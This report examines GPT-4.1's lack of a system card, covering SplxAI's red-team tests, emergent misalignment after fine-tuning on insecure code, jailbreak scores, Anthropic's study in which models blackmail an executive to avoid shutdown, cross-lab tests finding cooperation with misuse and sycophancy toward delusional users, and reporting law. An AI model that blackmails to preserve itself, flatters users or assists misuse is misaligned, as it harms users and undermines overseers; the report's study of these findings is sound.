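SplxAI published the earliest detailed test on 22 April, eight days after the release, in *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025). SplxAI expected many businesses to switch their chatbots from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 without checking how the new model handled misuse.

SplxAI set up a chatbot for a fictional finance company with wealthy clients. It wrote the chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The prompt described the company's products and listed 15 security directives, including one to decline off-topic requests. SplxAI also put a fake administrator login and a fake payment token in the prompt to see whether the chatbot would reveal them. It then ran the chatbot on both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and used its software to test it with more than 1,000 attack scenarios. The scenarios covered 11 categories, such as data theft,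 phishing, profanity and recommending competitors.

SplxAI tried three system prompts:

- With the original prompt, which suited GPT-4o, about three times as many attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 as against GPT-4o. (SplxAI's own summary puts the figure at "more than 2x".)
- SplxAI then edited the prompt to follow OpenAI's advice on instructing GPT-4.1. GPT-4o completed about 9% of the requests that fell outside the chatbot's job, and GPT-4.1 completed nearly 30%.
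- With a prompt that SplxAI wrote from scratch for GPT-4.1, the model rejected most of the attacks. The firm did not try this prompt on GPT-4o.

The models differed most clearly in two categories, "off topic" and "intentional misuse". If SplxAI spread its scenarios evenly, those two categories had about 180 in total, enough to rule out chance as the explanation for a gap between 9% and 30%.

SplxAI concluded that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely to allow misuse, but none of the misuse in its published examples was dangerous. GPT-4.1 wrote some text, wrote some code, answered a trivia question and converted units when it should have stuck to finance. A bank would not want to pay for strangers' programming help, and it might be embarrassed by what its chatbot wrote.

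SplxAI suspected that GPT-4.1 strayed because it follows explicit instructions closely and infers less from vague ones. A developer can spell out what a chatbot should do far more easily than everything it should not do. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the original prompt explicitly told the chatbot to decline irrelevant requests and even gave a question about Formula 1 as an example of one.

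The edited prompt is also a poor test of OpenAI's advice. SplxAI called its changes slight, but it removed an instruction to view users' input critically and a whole section on specific threats. Those cuts might explain why the chatbot did worse after the edit. The comparison between the two models is sounder because both used the same prompt.

SplxAI had a commercial interest in the result. It sells the platform it used for the test, and it concluded that businesses need continuous, automated testing. It also didn't publish the full list of scenarios, so nobody else can repeat the experiment exactly. But it published all three system prompts and reported that carefully rewriting the prompt largely solved the problem, which suggests it wasn't only trying to frighten customers.

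A system card might not have revealed this. The standard refusal tests would not have, because converting units breaks no OpenAI policy. OpenAI's tests of conflicting instructions are more relevant, since they measure whether a user can persuade a model to break a developer's rules. But they cover particular rules, such as the maths tutor's, and a model could do well on them and still go off topic.

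Practical advice would have helped developers more than another score. SplxAI complained that OpenAI's launch post did not tell developers to revise their old prompts. The post did mention that GPT-4.1 takes instructions literally, and OpenAI explained this in more detail in a separate guide. A system card that compared the two models on the same developer instructions could have made the warning easier to notice.

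### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Also in April, the AI researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1 was unusually prone to a strange effect that he and his colleagues had discovered in GPT-4o.

The researchers had described the effect in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks whose sample answers contained undisclosed security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it gave users dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o did not give such answers. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment because they had trained the model only to write insecure code, and the broader misalignment emerged from that training.

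In control experiments, the effect did not appear when the researchers fine-tuned the model on secure code, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. It also did not appear when they used the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure examples to use in a class. The effect apparently arose because the original sample answers gave people harmful code without a warning.

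Evans's team then repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and found a higher rate of misaligned answers than with GPT-4o. They also saw behaviour that was new to them, such as attempts to trick users into revealing their passwords. As before, the model did none of this after fine-tuning on secure code. The team published its work in *Nature* in January 2026 and reported rates of misaligned answers as high as 50%, depending on the model.

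Evans's team tested a version of GPT-4.1 that it had trained further on bad data, so its results don't describe the model that OpenAI sold. Some press coverage in April went too far by presenting them, alongside SplxAI's, as evidence that GPT-4.1 was less aligned than its predecessors. The effect matters to businesses that train the model further on their own material, which Microsoft had promised its customers they could do within days of the release. A company that trained it on old code full of security holes could accidentally do something like what the researchers did on purpose, although its data would presumably be more mixed.

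A system card would very probably not have shown the effect, because neither the release version of a model nor the unrestricted version that OpenAI often tested for its cards has been through this kind of fine-tuning. The task-specific versions that Steven Adler wanted OpenAI to test are meant to bring out dangerous skills, so they would not have helped much either. Even the usual refusal tests on the altered model might have missed the problem. In the GPT-4o experiments, models trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests, unlike models whose safeguards someone had deliberately trained away.

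The timing also counts in OpenAI's favour. The effect had been public for less than two months when GPT-4.1 came out, and Evans told TechCrunch that the field had no science for predicting such surprises. OpenAI could have repeated the February experiment before the release, since it needed only a few thousand examples, but no developer routinely included such a test in its system cards.

### OpenAI's own scores

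OpenAI published its first safety scores for GPT-4.1 on 14 May 2025, when it opened the Safety Evaluations Hub. VentureBeat listed the model's results, and eWEEK's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is ‘Making AI Models More* (2025) gave the range across all the models on the site. The last column of the table below shows GPT-4o's scores on the same kinds of test, taken from the GPT-4.5 system card of February. A perfect score is 1.

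| Test | GPT-4.1 | Range on the Hub | GPT-4o in February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard forbidden requests: no unsafe answer | 0.99 | most models at 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Harder forbidden requests: no unsafe answer | 0.86 | – | 0.83 |
| Jailbreaks written by human red teamers | 0.96 | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.97 |
| StrongReject jailbreaks | 0.23 | 0.23 to 0.85 | 0.37 |

On three of these tests, GPT-4.1 scored within three points of GPT-4o, which fits Johannes Heidecke's description of the two models as "at parity". That description is generous for StrongReject, where GPT-4.1 scored 14 points below GPT-4o's February result and had the lowest or joint-lowest score of any model on the Hub. OpenAI may have tested a different version of GPT-4o in February, and scores vary somewhat between runs. But GPT-4o had also scored 0.37 in the o3-mini card in January, so its figure seems fairly stable.

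GPT-4.1's StrongReject score of 0.23 on OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) counts only the most effective tenth of the jailbreak techniques, as in the o3-mini card, so it does not mean that 77% of all jailbreaks worked. If GPT-4.1 had answered with perfect safety against all the other techniques, its average over the whole set would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.23, or about 0.92. The true average could be much lower, because the published score does not measure the other nine tenths. The score does show that a person who tries many known techniques will probably find one that works.

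For the same reason, it is hard to say exactly how far GPT-4.1 was behind o3. VentureBeat reported that o3 and GPT-4o mini both did better than GPT-4.1 on StrongReject. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini gives o3 a score of 0.97, but that score is the share of safe answers across all the attacks, so comparing it with GPT-4.1's 0.23 would exaggerate the gap.

GPT-4.1's two highest scores are limited evidence of its safety. It got 0.99 on the standard forbidden requests, but so did nearly every OpenAI model. In a later system card, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI described its standard tests as "relatively saturated", meaning that they no longer separated good models from better ones. GPT-4.1's 0.96 on human-written jailbreaks, which VentureBeat took as a sign of robust safety in ordinary use, was about the middle of the Hub's range. OpenAI ran that test with prompts it had already collected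 from red teamers, and people who adapted their attacks to GPT-4.1 might have succeeded more often.

GPT-4.1 also scored 0.71 for obeying the system message when a user contradicted it. Models on the Hub ranged from 0.50 to 0.85, so GPT-4.1 looks average on this test, which is the Hub's nearest equivalent to SplxAI's. OpenAI's models generally had more trouble when users contradicted a developer's message, scoring from 0.15 to 0.77. In tests of factual knowledge without web search, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 40% of general questions and 63% of questions about people. Both results were in the upper half of the range.

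### What a full system card would have added

OpenAI itself did not present the Hub as a replacement for system cards. It called the results a "subset" of its safety evaluations and a "snapshot", and advised readers to consider them alongside its cards and Preparedness assessments. For GPT-4.1 there was no card to consult. Judging by the cards for o3-mini and GPT-4.5, one would have added:

- the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and the Safety Advisory Group's conclusions from them;
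- tests by outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, if they had access to the model;
- results from human red teamers, or at least from prompts that had defeated earlier models;
- tests with images, which GPT-4.1 accepts but the Hub did not cover;
- a description of the training data and of the version tested;
- OpenAI's explanation of odd or disappointing results, such as the 0.23 on StrongReject.

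The largest gap is the lack of dangerous-capability results. Given o3's results, GPT-4.1's would probably have been unremarkable, but only a test could show whether its skill at repairing software carried over to hacking.

The explanation of odd results might have been more useful in practice. GPT-4.1 was newer than GPT-4o and better at following instructions, yet it did worse against the best jailbreaks. Perhaps a model that takes instructions more literally does the same with a jailbreaker's instructions, which would fit SplxAI's theory about off-topic requests. OpenAI had the data to check this, but outsiders had only one number to work from.

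### Blackmail in a simulated company

*Agentic Misalignment*, a summary of an Anthropic study dated 20 June 2025, describes experiments on 16 leading AI models from several developers, including GPT-4.1. The experiments tested what the models do when harmful behaviour is the only way to pursue a goal or avoid being replaced. The researchers placed each model in an invented company, gave it a harmless business goal and let it read sensitive information and send emails on its own.

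In the best-known scenario, the model learns from the company's emails that an executive is about to shut it down, and also that he is having an affair. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* gives the rates at which five popular models blackmailed him:

| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
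| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

The 80% rate applies only to a scenario that the researchers designed to make blackmail tempting and other options scarce. They had seen no such behaviour in real use. The comparison between models is more useful, and it gives no reason to single out GPT-4.1, which blackmailed less often than the leading models from Anthropic and Google.

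OpenAI's usual tests would not have found the blackmail. The closest test in its system cards is Apollo's work on scheming, which OpenAI included for GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had given Apollo access to GPT-4.1, Apollo might have noticed that the model would act against the people in charge of it under pressure. But a system card can report blackmail when a company looks for it. Anthropic had described similar behaviour in its card for Claude Opus 4 a month earlier.

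Later research of this kind has moved on to newer models. Anthropic's list of models tested for a 2026 follow-up includes GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 but not GPT-4.1, which developers could still use through the API. An older model can remain in products long after safety researchers stop examining it, so the results from its first months are more valuable.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

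In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4.1 along with GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI (2025) described as the models then powering ChatGPT. Both companies switched off some of their models' external safeguards, such as filters, so the results describe the models more than the finished products.

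In its half of the exercise, OpenAI mainly tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but it ran the same tests on its own models for comparison. For the jailbreak test, it asked the models 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised forms. It used the Hub's scoring method, so only about two attacks on each question counted. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly easier to jailbreak than either company's reasoning models.

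This result is fairly solid, because OpenAI's staff checked many of the answers by hand. They found that the automatic grader often marked a tactful refusal as a failure. Those mistakes accounted for most of the small gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models, but even allowing for them, OpenAI found "significantly more issues" with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

OpenAI added that it had already reported this weakness in both models, through its system cards and the Hub. GPT-4.1 had no system card, so OpenAI could only have been referring to the Hub for that model.

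In tests of conflicts between the system message and the user, the Claude models did best, o3 was just behind them, and OpenAI's other models, including GPT-4.1, were further behind. The comparison may favor Claude, because red teamers had written the conversations to exploit weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI reused the same conversations to test the other models.

Anthropic was more critical of GPT-4.1. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* describes its side of the exercise. Anthropic had Claude-based agents play users in thousands of long conversations with the models. In a separate test, an agent investigated each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time. Researchers also wrote some scenarios by hand.

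The main finding was that GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini were "much more willing" than o3 or the Claude models to cooperate with simulated misuse. The first three models gave detailed answers to requests about making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks, often with little persuasion. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that OpenAI's models were "more permissive than we would expect" with clearly harmful requests.

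This is hard to reconcile with GPT-4.1's score of 0.99 on OpenAI's standard forbidden requests. The most likely explanation is the system prompt, since OpenAI's models resisted least in Anthropic's tests when it was permissive. Developers who use the API write their own system prompts, and GPT-4.1 was mainly for them. A near-perfect score on plain requests is little evidence of how the model behaves when a developer's system prompt tells it to be compliant.

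Anthropic also tested for sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Every model did this to some extent. In the worst cases, models went along with the delusions of simulated users, some of whom were paranoid. GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so most often, typically after pushing back at first.

These results have several limitations. Anthropic used Claude models to summarise and score the conversations, which might have favoured Claude. It acknowledged that the scenarios were artificial and that safeguards outside the models might block many of these kinds of misuse in practice. The tests also measured whether a model would answer, and a detailed answer about a biological weapon may not be correct or useful. Anthropic's text-based set-up may also have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage, but that would not explain GPT-4.1's result, and o3 did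 well anyway.

Overall, Anthropic was "not acutely concerned" that any of the models would commit serious sabotage or escape human control. It was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* concluded that reasoning models resisted attacks while general chat models like GPT-4.1 were open to misuse. This is a fair summary of the jailbreak results but not of Anthropic's findings, because Anthropic listed o4-mini, a reasoning model, alongside GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o as much more willing to cooperate with misuse.

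The results also weaken one of OpenAI's reasons for not publishing a card. Heidecke compared GPT-4.1's intelligence with o3's, but GPT-4.1 cooperated with harmful requests more readily than o3 in both companies' tests. Someone looking for help with a crime might get more from a weaker model if the stronger one refuses.

A system card would not necessarily have revealed all of these problems. It would have included the jailbreak weakness, since OpenAI had measured it by May at the latest. It would almost certainly have omitted sycophancy, because OpenAI first published evaluations of that in August, with GPT-5. It may also have missed the willingness to help with harmful requests. OpenAI reported in o4-mini's full system card that the model resisted jailbreaks about as well as o1, but four months later Anthropic found that both o4-mini and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than o3 to assist with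 misuse.

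## Who decides when a safety report is due: practice and law to December 2026

OpenAI seems never to have published a system card for GPT-4.1. It has since reported on many small and API-only models, often within the card for a larger one, but not always on the "pro" versions of its strongest models. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a report with each new model that took more than a fixed amount of computing power to train. Whether GPT-4.1 would need a report today depends mainly on how much computing power its training used, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

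### GPT-4.1's retirement

In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini from ChatGPT on 13 February but keep them in the API. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October as the API shutdown date for GPT-4.1 nano. On 14 October, OpenAI told developers that it would remove GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini from the API on 14 January 2027. So developers could still use both models in early December 2026, and they will have had GPT-4.1 for 21 months by the shutdown.

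OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timetable. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1 without citing any such concern, and set the same date for GPT-4o.

OpenAI recommends that developers replace GPT-4.1 with GPT-6 Luna, a small reasoning model that costs $0.10 per million input tokens, a twentieth of GPT-4.1's launch price. When OpenAI released Luna on 22 September 2026, it added an appendix on the model to the system card for its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Developers who switch will therefore have a published safety assessment of the model they are using, which they lacked with GPT-4.1.

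### How OpenAI has documented later models

OpenAI's treatment of small models changed within four months of the GPT-4.1 release. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (7 August 2025) covers six versions of GPT-5, focusing on the two main ones, with evaluations of the others in an appendix. One of the six, gpt-5-thinking-nano, is a small model for developers that OpenAI presented as the successor to GPT-4.1 nano.

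OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a flagship, Sol, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treated all three as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. In April 2025, even o3 had not reached High in any category. By July 2026, then, a low price no longer meant that a model was below the level at which OpenAI requires extra safeguards.

For smaller model updates, OpenAI often extends an existing card. It documented GPT-5.2 in *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), where it explained that its safety measures were largely the same as before. Some specialised models get their own cards, including GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was the first OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

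OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a card for an image generator and one for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The classifier is not a frontier model in the usual sense, so OpenAI's reason for not publishing a GPT-4.1 card, that the model was not a frontier model, does not describe its later practice.

The table sorts a sample of releases by their documentation. Most of the 2026 dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog*, its record of changes to the API.

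| Model | Release | Safety documentation |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | June 2025 | No card; OpenAI referred users to o3's |
| GPT-5 mini and nano versions | August 2025 | Appendix to the GPT-5 card |
| GPT-5.2 Instant and Thinking | December 2025 | Update to the GPT-5 card |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | No card of its own |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Full card |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | Full card |
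| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | No card of its own |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | One full card for all three |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Full card |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September 2026 | Appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October 2026 | Addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card |
| GPT-6 Cyber (approved users only) | 5 November 2026 | Full card |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | System card |

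Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the last of these in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published both a card and a shorter safety overview. In the overview, OpenAI reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In the card, OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra had lower "monitorability" than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that bad behaviour was harder for others to detect from signs such as the model's written reasoning.

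The clearest gap concerns the pro versions. A pro version of GPT-5 runs the same model as the ordinary version but uses more computing power on each answer, working along several lines at once. OpenAI did not rerun most of its safety evaluations on the pro version, because it considered the ordinary model's results "strong proxies". It did rerun the biology evaluations, because the ordinary model was already near the High threshold there and extra computing power could raise its scores.

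That exception is a good argument for testing other pro versions. The same model writes the answers, so its refusals may not change much, but customers pay for pro to get better answers to hard questions, some of which are dangerous. GPT-5.4 Pro was probably among the strongest systems for expert-level questions when it came out. The card OpenAI published that day was for GPT-5.4 Thinking and did not show how much more the pro version could do in biology or hacking.

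OpenAI has published part of a rule for choosing which models to report on. In May 2026 it promised to document its risk assessments for every model that certain laws cover, and to publish details at launch "in system cards or in other reporting". It has not published a rule for models outside those laws, or for deciding whether a model gets a full card or an addendum. The classifier's card and the lack of cards for pro versions suggest that it still decides many cases one at a time.

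### Training compute as a legal trigger

The laws that now matter most set thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations, mostly additions and multiplications, used to train a model, rather than on which model is best. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The European Union's is 10²⁵, a tenth of that.

A common estimate of a language model's training compute is six times its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) times the number of tokens it learns from. Suppose a company trains a model with 300 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

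6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations

That model is over the European threshold but well under California's. The company could train it further with up to another 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations before crossing California's threshold.

A compute threshold has some clear advantages over the scope clause in the White House commitments. A company can work out a model's training compute before releasing it, or even before training starts. The threshold also doesn't change when a competitor releases a better model, so GPT-4.1 could not have been exempt from a report because it scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

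The main weakness of compute thresholds is that compute only loosely predicts what a model can do. Better training methods let companies build more capable models with less compute, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below a fixed threshold. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models "behind the frontier" might pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state might then need more legislation.

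### What California requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces its text. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by treating a new product as a small addition to an old model.

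The developer must publish a "transparency report" before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, except when the main purpose is to develop or test it. An API launch clearly counts, so the argument over whether GPT-4.1's April release was "public" would not arise.

Every developer of a frontier model must state in its report:

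- its website and a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date, languages and types of output;
- the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. They have to describe how far outside evaluators were involved and what else they did to follow their own published safety framework. A company can publish all this in a system card but does not have to.

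The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A report could meet the law without any refusal scores or jailbreak results, so OpenAI could have left out GPT-4.1's weak StrongReject score.

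Companies may redact reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A large developer that fails to publish a compliant report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to collect. Bad publicity would probably harm a company of OpenAI's size more than the fine.

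### The European and New York rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, but can argue that its model is an exception. Unlike SB 53, the Act also lets the regulator designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach.

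Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following its voluntary Code of Practice. A developer that follows the Code gives the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report when it puts the model on the market. The report describes the model, the developer's risk assessment, its safeguards and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the Code, has separate sections for what goes into these reports and when to update them.

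The public can expect less information than the regulator. The Code calls for a published summary of the Model Report only if and as far as it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The Act does require a public summary of a model's training data, but that is no substitute for safety results. In the summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ticked a box to confirm that it had obtained private datasets from third parties and wrote "N/A" in the field for listing the publicly known ones.

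New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the act and the laws of California and Illinois all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York revised its act to bring it closer to California's SB 53, and it appears to use the same compute threshold and require a similar report at deployment.

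### GPT-4.1 under the three laws

None of these laws required a report when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025. The EU gave developers until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance, and OpenAI plans to withdraw GPT-4.1 seven months before that. If OpenAI released the same model today, the laws would apply as follows.

| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code | New York RAISE Act |
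|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Apparently as in California |
| Who receives the report | The public | The AI Office; the public gets a summary if necessary | Apparently the public |
| Deadline | At or before deployment | When the model goes on the market | Apparently at or before deployment |
| GPT-4.1 | Due only if over the threshold | A report to the regulator is likely; a public summary is uncertain | As in California, but only from January 2027 |

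OpenAI would meet most of California's conditions. Its revenue is far above $500 million, and GPT-4.1 is a general-purpose model that OpenAI offered to all developers as part of a new series. The remaining condition depends on the model's training compute, which is unknown.

GPT-4.1's price is weak evidence of how much compute its training used. It was far cheaper than GPT-4.5, which suggests a much smaller model. Smaller models usually take less compute to train, so GPT-4.1 may well have been below 10²⁶ operations. But a company can train a small model for a long time to make it cheap to run later, and prices also reflect profit margins and competition. GPT-4.1 is more likely to have passed the EU's lower threshold, though that is also a guess.

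How OpenAI made the model could also affect how much compute counts. If GPT-4.1 is GPT-4o with further training, California's rule adds the compute for both stages. If OpenAI instead trained a new, smaller model on a larger model's output, the rule's text does not clearly include the compute used to train the larger one. The EU's Act is a little broader because its preamble counts the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data, but it does not clearly cover the larger model's original training either.

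GPT-4.1 mini and nano would be less likely than GPT-4.1 to need reports, since they were presumably even smaller. California's trigger doesn't depend on how many people use a model, so mini could go without a report even though it was the version free ChatGPT users got.

Suppose GPT-4.1 was over California's threshold. OpenAI would have had to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment by the time developers got access on 14 April 2025. Outsiders would have learned something about the model's dangerous capabilities. OpenAI would not have needed to run weeks of new tests, because the law requires only the assessments that the company's own framework prescribes.

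### Where the company still decides

SB 53 does not require developers to publish their models' training compute, and system cards usually omit it. The training section of OpenAI's GPT-5 card describes the kinds of data used and how OpenAI filtered them, but does not give the number of operations used in training. OpenAI's cards can be vague even on subjects they cover. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored OpenAI zero on disclosure of how it acquired the training data for o3 and o4-mini, although their system card had a section on data.

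If OpenAI said today that a model was below the legal threshold, outsiders could not check. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. It also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. These protections depend on someone inside the company noticing a problem and being willing to report it.

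"Substantially modified" leaves more room for judgement, because SB 53 does not define it. A large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report. OpenAI offers developers the latest ChatGPT chat model under the name chat-latest, and it changed the model behind that name in June, August and October 2026. If the models are above the threshold, OpenAI has to decide each time whether a report is due.

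Pro versions are a harder case because they use more computing power to answer questions, while the threshold counts only the computing power used in training. If OpenAI sells an existing model with a pro setting, it can argue that it has neither trained a new model nor modified the old one. The law may therefore have the same gap as OpenAI's own practice.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model. It must consider how simple the definition is to apply and whether people outside the company can verify that a model meets it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

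### How OpenAI reads its duties

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the new laws. The Preparedness Framework, whose coverage rule OpenAI had cited after the GPT-4.1 release, remained its basis for managing the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers frontier models as California defines them and models with systemic risk as the EU defines them. Under this framework, the legal definition determines what counts as frontier, whereas in April 2025 OpenAI left the word undefined. OpenAI contrasts this with its Preparedness Framework, which it says "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds".

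For each model in scope, OpenAI records its risk assessment and safeguards in a Safety and Security Model Report. OpenAI also uses this EU term for California's transparency report, although California requires publication and the EU mostly requires a report to the regulator. OpenAI says it publishes details at launch in system cards or other reporting. That wording allows for an appendix or an addendum, and any published document with the required information satisfies California's SB 53.

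The new framework groups risks into four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control (when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model). For most of these, OpenAI describes three tiers of capability. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may address that risk better than testing beforehand. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so the new laws have brought a related risk back into its published policies.

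SB 53 requires OpenAI to describe how it decides that a model has changed enough for a new report, but OpenAI's framework does not give a test for this. The closest passage concerns models subject to EU law. In it, OpenAI says it will update a Model Report if the reasons for accepting the model's risks no longer hold, for example because further training has materially changed what the model can do. The passage does not specify how much change is material.

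OpenAI also says that it "may" run "lighter-touch" evaluations "from time to time" when it releases an updated model, to find out whether the report needs updating. This could work well for a model like GPT-4.1, but OpenAI does not commit to running them and gives no score that would trigger a new report. A court could reasonably ask whether that satisfies the statute.

Under the framework, OpenAI reviews every six months whether to update the Model Reports for its "most capable" frontier models. It will skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. GPT-4.1 was one of the company's most capable models for at most two days after its release, so it could have spent nearly all of its 21 months in the API without a scheduled review.

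### Complaints and enforcement

No government appears to have penalised OpenAI for a missing or late safety report as of early December 2026. The closest case is an allegation about GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 14 September that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control.

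OpenAI had published a long card for Astra with a section on alignment, so the complaint concerns what the card left out. Tests of how often a model misbehaves are relevant to loss of control, but they do not necessarily show which of OpenAI's three risk tiers the model belongs in. If OpenAI assessed Astra's tier but did not summarise the assessment, it may have broken the rule on what a transparency report must contain. If its framework required the assessment and OpenAI never did it, it may have broken the separate duty to follow its own framework. Either violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million, but only the attorney general can bring a case.

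The Midas Project had made an earlier accusation in February 2026, about the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that OpenAI had treated the model as High risk in cybersecurity without putting in place the protections against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. A company that writes its own framework can also explain afterwards what it meant, which makes the duty to follow it harder to enforce.

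California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation of OpenAI, but it concerns incidents involving the company's models, not a missing system card. The incidents include a July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

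OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it argued that the law should go further, as Fortune (2026) reported. One expert told Fortune that stricter rules might help prevent a catastrophe but might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Whatever OpenAI's motive, a company that already writes long system cards would have less trouble with a stricter reporting rule than a company that doesn't.

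### David Robinson's departure

In October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, announced that he had quit. He had spent three and a half years at the company and worked on the reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

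Robinson did not think another rule would solve the problem. He called OpenAI's culture "broken" and wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear power plant. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument about "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving safeguards. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable. He gave the Hugging Face breach as an example.

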